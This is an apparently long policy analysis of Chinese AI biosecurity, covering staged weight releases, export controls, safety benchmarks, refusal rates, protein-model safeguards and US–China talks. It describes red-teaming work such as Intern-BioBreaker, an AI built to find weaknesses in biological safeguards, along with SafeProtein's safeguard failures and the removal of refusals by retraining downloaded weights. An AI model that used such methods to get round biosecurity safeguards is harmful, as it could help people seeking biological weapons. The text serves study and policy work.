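In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai decided on its own to hold back the weights of its language model GLM-5.3 because of cyber risk. It published them about two weeks later. Concordia AI classed this as a "staged model release", in which a developer first gives access to a small group or through its own service, and releases the weights later.

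A delay makes sense for software because, if a model is good at finding security holes, the people who maintain important programs can use the time to find and close them. Two weeks would help much less against a biological threat, since nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system that quickly and a new vaccine takes months at best. A staged release of a genome model would still give outside experts time to test it and synthesis companies time to adjust their screening, but the developer would have to be willing to cancel the final stage if the tests went badly.

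BGI and Zhejiang Lab described no such delay for Genos-10B or Genos-m. BGI did not present its launch of Genos-Mutation and Genos-Reg on its cloud platform as a safety measure, though it might look like the first stage of a release.

### How long will the openness last?

Those who expect tighter control point to the powers the ministries are acquiring. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the state has created a veto while promising not to use it. The veto's triggers would cover almost any leading Chinese model, and they extend to chip design and computing clusters, which pose no obvious risk of misuse. The article infers that the aim is leverage over foreign users. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) likewise describes the biotechnology controls as part of a search for new sources of leverage. More models will probably fall in scope, since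 Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters.

Others expect openness to last because China still lacks chips and its companies still need foreign users' trust. Colville expects open releases to continue much as before and thinks the priority is to monitor them. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, describe the revision as routine and say it won't impede technological exchange. Thorbecke takes a middle position in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them.

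Chinese companies could also release fewer open weights without a state order, since they can earn money by selling access instead. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its best models.

The optimists have the better case for the next year or so. The ministries would not have written so many concessions to open source into a measure meant to end it, and they let the first releases through within days. Biological AI models are still less likely to be restricted. Even if strictly enforced, the proposed thresholds would delay a two-trillion-parameter chatbot long before they affected a ten-billion-parameter model of viruses. The ministries could change that by adding a catalogue entry for models that design pathogens or toxins. They would not need a new law, since they have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001.

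## What have safety tests of Chinese models found?

To restrict the release of dangerous biological models, officials would need a way to identify them. Chinese testers have mostly examined general-purpose language models. These models' knowledge of biology is growing quickly, and their refusals of dangerous questions are often unreliable. Few testers have examined protein models for misuse, and there is no known published test of a Chinese genome model such as Genos-m. Even a well-run test provides little information about the risk of publishing weights, because people can alter a model after downloading it.

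### Yellow lines and red lines

In 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework for advanced AI with Concordia AI. One of its seven areas covers biological and chemical risks. In each area, developers compare their test results with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an unacceptable risk. The two lines create three zones, and the last column of the table is an inference about what each zone means for open weights.

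| Zone | What the developer should do | Could the developer publish the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it | Yes, but nobody can monitor the downloaded copies |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment | Hardly, because a download page gives no control over users |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | No |

Under the framework, testers consider what a model can do, who might misuse it and where it will run. In biology, a model that corrects laboratory protocols as well as an expert would be a natural early warning. To place a model beyond the red line, testers would need a credible account of how a particular kind of attacker could use it to cause severe harm, in addition to a high score.

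In the laboratory's 2025 tests, no recent model crossed a red line in any area. But the testers could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and they wanted a closer analysis of possible attacks before drawing a conclusion. A cautious developer would treat that as a reason to limit access, but the framework is voluntary, and Chinese companies have continued to publish language models.

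### Concordia AI's scores for biology

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares language models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Some of the biology tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how often it refuses. The table gives the results from Concordia AI's summary, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

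| Test | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Answering questions about cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | The best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them; 35% refused fewer than half |
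| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions from another set | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them; 35% refused fewer than 20% |

The high-scoring models that Concordia AI names in these biology results are all American (o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), so its summary doesn't show that any Chinese model had beaten the experts by late 2025. The two refusal tests also gave quite different results for the same group of models, so a company could look much safer by choosing which test to report.

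Concordia AI's Risk Index combines capability and safety. The summary gives no formula, so readers can't recalculate a model's index from its scores. It does explain a simpler comparison, which excludes a model if another is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety is excluded if another scores 70 and 40. Most of the remaining models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

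The record for the highest biological Risk Index of any model rose by 38% over the year. This record can't fall, and a single high-risk model can raise it, so it is a poor guide to the typical model. Among Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax became riskier in biology and then improved, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. The index for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout.

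Open-weight models scored about the same as closed ones in most areas but "notably lower" in biology. It is unclear from the summary whether they scored lower on capability, which would be reassuring, on safety, which would be worrying, or on both.

In May 2026, Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in its August update it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Both announcements could be true, because a model's abilities can grow faster than its safeguards. The August headline doesn't tie the threshold to biology, so it isn't evidence that a Chinese model has crossed a biological red line. Some of the increase may also come from changes to the tests or the scale, which are common in new versions.

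### Two foreign tests and a government benchmark

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model from Z.ai. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Such tasks can have legitimate purposes, so a model should not refuse all of them, but GLM-5.2 is evidently not separating the worrying requests from the rest.

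In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, an American non-profit that designs biosecurity tests, compared 52 models from ten major developers. The share of dangerous questions that a model refused ranged from below 10% to almost all. Even the best open-weight model refused less than half. Many of the weakest results came from older or smaller models, so the gap between open and closed models may partly reflect which ones SecureBio chose to test.

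The Chinese government tests AI models through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In February 2026, CAICT added "misuse in dangerous domains" to its AI Safety Benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. That category could include biology, but CAICT's first results of the year were about AI agents on phones and other devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. No biology scores are publicly known. CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models, so a hospital or a foreign regulator couldn't use them to choose a safer model.

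### Can a protein model learn to avoid toxins?

Researchers at Zhejiang University further trained protein models to make them less likely to produce dangerous designs. They built a database that links harmful proteins to safe ones with related biological properties and used it to teach models to prefer the safe ones. AI Safety in China reports that the method made three models, ProtGPT2, ProGen2 and InstructProtein, safer while preserving their useful abilities.

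The preference is part of the weights, so it would remain after an open release. But it would mainly protect against careless use, because someone who wanted the harmful proteins might weaken it by training the model further.

A second group, from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton, tested how well existing safeguards work. Its project, SafeProtein, used 429 experimentally confirmed toxins and viral proteins to test models including ESM3, from an American company, and DPLM-2, which ByteDance researchers helped build. The group found serious flaws, and in the worst case the safeguards failed in most attempts.

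SafeProtein shows that developers shouldn't assume their safeguards work. It is weaker evidence that the models help an attacker, because the proteins in the test are already known to science and reproducing one reveals little that a specialist couldn't find elsewhere. A new protein that does the same harm is a greater worry, but testing whether a model can design one is much harder. A computer can predict whether an unfamiliar protein would be toxic, but only a laboratory can confirm it, and making the protein to test it is risky.

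Both projects date from 2025 and show that Chinese scientists regard the misuse of protein models as a real research problem. The developers of the Genos models have published no comparable work.

### Intern-BioBreaker

The most ambitious Chinese test so far combined attacks on language models with laboratory experiments, so that the assessment didn't depend only on how alarming a model's answers looked. For the attacks, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Intern-BioBreaker, an AI model that looks for weaknesses in other models' biological safeguards, which they describe in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*.

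The researchers warn that the biological abilities of leading language models may be outgrowing their safeguards. More generally, safeguards can fail when a capable tester tries to get around them. These findings are about language models and don't measure what a protein or genome model can do by itself.

Xu Jia, a co-author from the Shanghai laboratory, was a guest on an August 2026 episode of the Tsinghua CISS podcast that covered how to move beyond "text-level refusal tests" and measure how much AI adds to a user's abilities. That is the right direction, but it creates a problem, because a careful laboratory would not publish a model trained to defeat biological safeguards.

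### Why a high score doesn't prove danger

Most biology tests ask for written answers, but an attacker has to obtain materials, carry out delicate work and notice when it has gone wrong. A model could explain every step correctly to someone who lacks the skill to carry it out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that even tests designed to measure practical laboratory skill leave out many real complications.

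The public tests have also become too easy. Epoch AI found that models quickly reached top scores on all the tests it examined. Once several models score close to full marks, a test can no longer distinguish a useful assistant from one with worrying abilities. Companies have private tests, but they often publish too little about their methods for outsiders to interpret the results.

SecureBio has an interest in its tests being taken seriously, but it acknowledges in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question". Experts disagree about what prevents attacks now, so they can't be sure which model ability would remove that obstacle. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* stresses that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the skills and resources.

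That rarity could be a reason to worry about AI if lack of skill holds those people back. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting one assembled answer and searching for the pieces yourself. On this view, a high score matters because it shows the model could save a novice from searching and failing. I think this is a good reason to follow up a high score with a better test, but not to treat the score as a measure of danger.

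A better test would give the same harmless laboratory task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a new model may come out before they finish. They also measure how much the model helps the participants, so a trial with students would be weak evidence of how much it helps a trained virologist, who is more likely to use a genome model.

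A low score calls for the same caution, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or tested a language model alone when a user would connect it to other software.

### What happens to a refusal after download?

When a tester questions a chatbot on its maker's website, the answers depend partly on the company's filters, which are not part of the model's weights. If a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous questions online, it may refuse far fewer when someone runs the same weights on a private computer.

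Testers can avoid part of this problem by running the published weights themselves. They would then measure the refusals the developer trained into the model. But users can weaken those refusals by retraining the model, so the results apply only to the model as released.

Chinese researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. AI Safety in China describes two attempts, both with language models:

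- A team at South China University of Technology trained models to give harmless but irrelevant answers to dangerous questions. If someone then retrains the model for harm, it loses much of its general ability to follow instructions.
- A team from Peking University and Tsinghua University tried to erase harmful knowledge from a finished model. The researchers say that retraining can't bring it back.

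The second claim is strong. The team tested it on school science subjects and a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge, but a determined attacker may try things the team didn't. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for genome models, which don't follow instructions and whose harmful knowledge is hard to separate from the rest of their biological knowledge.

Developers can instead leave dangerous data out of training, as TC260 recommends and as the makers of Evo 2 did. This should last longer than a refusal, because a user who wants the missing ability has to find suitable data and pay for more training. SecureBio has given developers lists of dangerous biological topics to use as filters for language models. A genome model would instead need a list of viruses and other organisms to exclude.

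Further training can partly restore the ability, as the Frontier Model Forum warned, so how long the protection lasts depends on how hard it is to train the model on the missing data. Many genomes of dangerous viruses are public, and biological models are often small, so the cost of retraining may not deter a skilled group. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could also help people modify a biological model or build a harmful one from scratch. If they are right, leaving data out gives only temporary protection, which will last for less time each year.

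### Who runs the tests, and who pays?

Two of the main testers have state support. Concordia AI has described CAICT as government-backed and the Shanghai laboratory as state-backed. Ng, who works at Concordia AI, calls it a "Beijing based social enterprise" in *AI Policy in China*. Concordia AI's summary of the first monitoring report does not name a funder. It also helped write the yellow-line and red-line framework and publishes the newsletter that reports on much of this research.

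Developers also test their own models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), reviewers credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk. They also found that external reviews across the industry were "far from independent" and that disclosures still fell short. Companies can easily avoid embarrassing results when they choose their reviewers and decide what to publish.

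The testers are in a position to influence Chinese standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026, and one of his deputies, Wei Kai, is from CAICT. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He could propose something like the yellow and red lines as a national standard. However, TC260 did not name biology in its priorities for the year, which included agents, risk grading and data security.

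Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread. They want a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. Such a centre would be especially useful for biology, because a university group with a new genome model is unlikely to have its own biosecurity testers.

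No Chinese company is publicly known to have delayed a model's release because of a biology test result, though Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cyber risk. Outside China, three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A Chinese company may have done the same, or dropped a model, without announcing it.

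A group of Chinese legal experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, has urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" when showing that their most advanced systems are safe. Developers of language models could start with the tests that Concordia AI already uses. Genome models have no comparable standard set of tests, and their developers have no duty to run one, so a model can be released without any test results that might have prevented it.

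## What does China say about AI and biology in international talks?

An international agreement could set common tests for genome models and require developers to run them. Chinese rules do neither, and the Chinese government is not known to have proposed such an agreement. When its diplomats discuss biology, they talk mostly about peaceful use and fair access to technology. Chinese experts have gone further in statements they signed with foreign colleagues, and some have asked governments to consider limits on publishing model weights, but those statements don't commit the state to anything.

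### The government's position at the BWC

The BWC has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added checks on compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that China took an active part in those talks and regretted their failure. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists seven topics that the current working group has to settle, including verification, international cooperation, scientific developments and transparency.

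China already accepts such checks on its chemical industry. In November 2025 its delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said the country had accepted more than 500 industrial inspections. Biology is harder to inspect. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* points out that ordinary drug and medical research can mask a weapons programme. A protocol would also be aimed at weapons programmes run by states, and would not by itself require anyone to test a protein model before publishing it.

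Chinese statements regularly raise access to technology. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives members a right to exchange biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. After the 2022 review conference, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that China's proposal on sharing biotechnology reflected the will of most members, especially developing countries (Global Times, *China’s proposal at Biological Weapons Convention reflects common will of developing countries*, 2022). Ambassador Shen Jian asked a UN committee to promote the "inclusive and shared benefits" of science (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that participants at a November 2025 workshop with Southeast Asian countries reaffirmed the right to peaceful use and endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines as a practical model.

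Open weights fit this position well. A hospital in a poor country can download Genos-m for free, which is the kind of sharing China asks of rich countries. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If China asked BWC members to restrict the weights of biological models, it would contradict its own position, though it could still support a narrow exception for the most dangerous models.

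There is no known Chinese proposal to BWC members on biological AI models. A planned science and technology mechanism would be a natural place to study these models. In 2025, 39 countries, including the United States, sponsored a working paper on two mechanisms, this one and another for international cooperation. CBW Events does not list China among the sponsors. This is weak evidence of China's views, since a country can support a mechanism without sponsoring every paper about it.

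### AI and chemicals, but not AI and biology

On 27 November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control. In it, the government warned that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were becoming "increasingly prominent", according to AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI.

The newsletter suggests the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety it had held with the OPCW. That seems more likely than officials seeing no biological risk, because TC260 had listed biological weapons among the dangers of AI a year earlier. But the omission still matters to a foreign diplomat looking for China's official view, because a white paper states the central government's position, while TC260 gives technical advice.

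Judging by its known statements, China's delegation has been more active on AI at the OPCW than at the BWC. In November 2025 it supported a deep role for the OPCW in AI governance and offered to hold the Shanghai workshop again. This may be partly because the BWC has only a tiny support unit.

One official position does cover biological misuse by terrorists. In a July speech, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第 109 届执理会议题 8“打击化学恐怖主义问题”下所作的发言* (2025), China's delegation to the OPCW called for stronger supervision of emerging technologies to keep sensitive ones from terrorists. It also supported negotiating a treaty against chemical and biological terrorism. Such a treaty would probably punish people who deliberately help attackers, so a laboratory that posts model weights for everyone would be hard to prosecute under it.

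A report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, falls between official and expert opinion. In it, about 40 Chinese and foreign contributors called for joint restrictions on AI in sensitive fields, including biological weapons, and for emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment. AI Safety in China says the report could influence the CAC, but notes that the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI.

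### What Chinese experts have signed

Three recent statements have Chinese backing. The oldest, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), came out of a dialogue, mainly about military AI, among Chinese, American and other experts. Its endorsers include Concordia AI and Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy.

In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. It followed "Track II" talks, in which experts from two countries meet without representing their governments.

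The third came from an April 2026 meeting in London of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together leading AI scientists. The participants included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages.

| Statement | Testing models | Releasing models | Screening DNA orders |
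| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INHR, December 2025 | Regular safety evaluations, plus risk assessments before developers build biological AI models | Governments should consider when to limit access to weights | Policies for synthesis companies, users and makers of desktop machines |
| NTI and CACDA, February 2026 | Joint assessment of emerging risks, but no specific tests | No request | Mandatory checks on sequences and customers |
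| London, April 2026 | National capacity to test leading models, with early access for authorities | Filtered training data for open models; only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities | Comprehensive and mandatory |

The INHR recommendations deal most directly with protein and genome models, because they expressly cover models trained substantially on biological data. Item 10 recommends that governments consider "whether and how" to limit open access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Like TC260, the text doesn't define "sensitive". The Wuhan group's genome model of human viruses would be an obvious case to discuss, but people could argue either way about Genos-m.

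The INHR text also addresses the danger of making a harmful molecule in order to test it. INHR's experts advise testers to develop safe stand-in experiments instead of making genuinely dangerous constructs.

The London participants wrote mainly about "frontier" systems, which usually means the largest general-purpose models. They described filtering training data as one of the few protections available for open weights, but conceded that it would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, not stop it permanently. They also proposed levels of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that developers would not make the most serious judgments alone.

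The statement's strictest request on biology is that only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to "high-consequence" AI capabilities and datasets until other defences improve. To meet that condition, the developer of a genome model would have to keep the weights private and check each user. The statement doesn't specify a capability threshold. It calls for legally binding thresholds that would delay the release of models with dangerous cyber abilities, but doesn't do the same for biology.

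Chinese experts have influenced official diplomacy before, as Tianjin University's specialists did with the Tianjin Guidelines. The government would find the requested DNA screening easier to adopt than limits on model weights, because screening would cost Chinese AI companies nothing.

### Xiao Xi on weak rules and closed databases

Xiao Xi, who heads the school of international and public affairs at Jilin University, has written an academic essay on gaps in global rules. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, she warns that removing a model's safety training could make it easier to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. International documents on AI consist mainly of non-binding principles, and the BWC has no legally binding way to verify compliance.

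Xiao blames some of this on rivalry between the great powers, which she says weakens trust and hampers cooperation. As a result, developing countries struggle to access biological databases they need for safety. For example, a health ministry facing an unfamiliar virus would want to compare the virus's genome with known ones. Xiao wants the UN to lead, and she expects AI to improve early warning and emergency decisions.

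Her complaint about databases conflicts with the London statement, which calls on governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen data. The viral genomes that help a laboratory identify an outbreak could also be used to restore a missing ability to an open model. Giving vetted institutions access could satisfy both sides, as long as universities in poorer countries can pass the vetting. China would also have to explain why it wants others to share data while it restricts foreign access to Chinese genomes.

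### Is biology on the agenda of the US–China dialogue?

Neither government has publicly put biology on the agenda of the AI dialogue they agreed to start in 2026, and none of the outcomes reported by early December mentions it. Biology could still come up under broader headings.

An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Carnegie Endowment says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The two presidents did agree later that year on human control over nuclear weapons.

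In Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to a new dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which could include people seeking biological weapons. That aim is hard to reconcile with open weights, which anyone can download, including non-state actors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named biosecurity as a field in which such groups were gaining dangerous abilities, but she was writing as an expert rather than for the government.

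In September the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons among the risks that worry both countries, but this is the article's description, not an official agenda. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network or accidentally shutting down a hospital. An outbreak could qualify if AI were found to have helped cause it, but publishing a genome model probably would not, because no harm would have occurred yet.

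Bessent's plan for November was more promising for biology. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Biological tests would be an obvious subject, at least for language models, but China might not have much to share. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year.

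After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent AI security risks (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told other leaders the same day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

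### Shared interest and rivalry

Goldsmith argues that the risks of open biological AI models threaten every state, so the United States and China should agree on common norms. An epidemic started by a terrorist in either country could reach the other within days. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also want the two governments to seek common ground on keeping AI from helping people acquire biological weapons. They cite a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models.

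I think the shared interest is real, but the two countries would give up different things by acting on it. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while China uses open models to gain influence abroad. Beijing would therefore see a limit on releasing weights as a concession. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, warns that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models.

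Mistrust on both sides makes agreement harder. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". On the American side, McGuire predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and recommends narrow talks backed by maximum pressure through export controls. That pressure would probably confirm the suspicion Sullivan describes.

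The two countries also compete in biotechnology. China's October export proposal would keep some biomedical methods in the country, and Chinese officials already restrict foreigners' access to the country's genomic data. A joint test of genome models could reveal which country's models were better at designing viruses, and each government might regard that as a secret.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, but this is less of an obstacle to controlling open models than to controlling state weapons programmes. If China and the United States agreed not to publish certain model weights, each could watch the download sites and test any models the other's laboratories posted. They could also place harmless test orders to check DNA suppliers' screening. A secret military laboratory would be much harder to detect, and a government that suspects its rival of having one may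 be reluctant to restrict its own scientists.

China and the United States might even come to agree on verification. China regretted the collapse of the protocol talks, and Trump and a senior State Department official have both spoken in favour of using AI to verify compliance with the BWC. The two governments would still have to agree on who runs the system and what data it may use.

Screening DNA orders looks like the easiest place to start. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests it as a possible first agreement, along with safeguards for models. CACDA and NTI have already agreed that screening should be mandatory. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its AI models to introduce it. China would need a new domestic rule, since its synthesis companies now appear to screen voluntarily.
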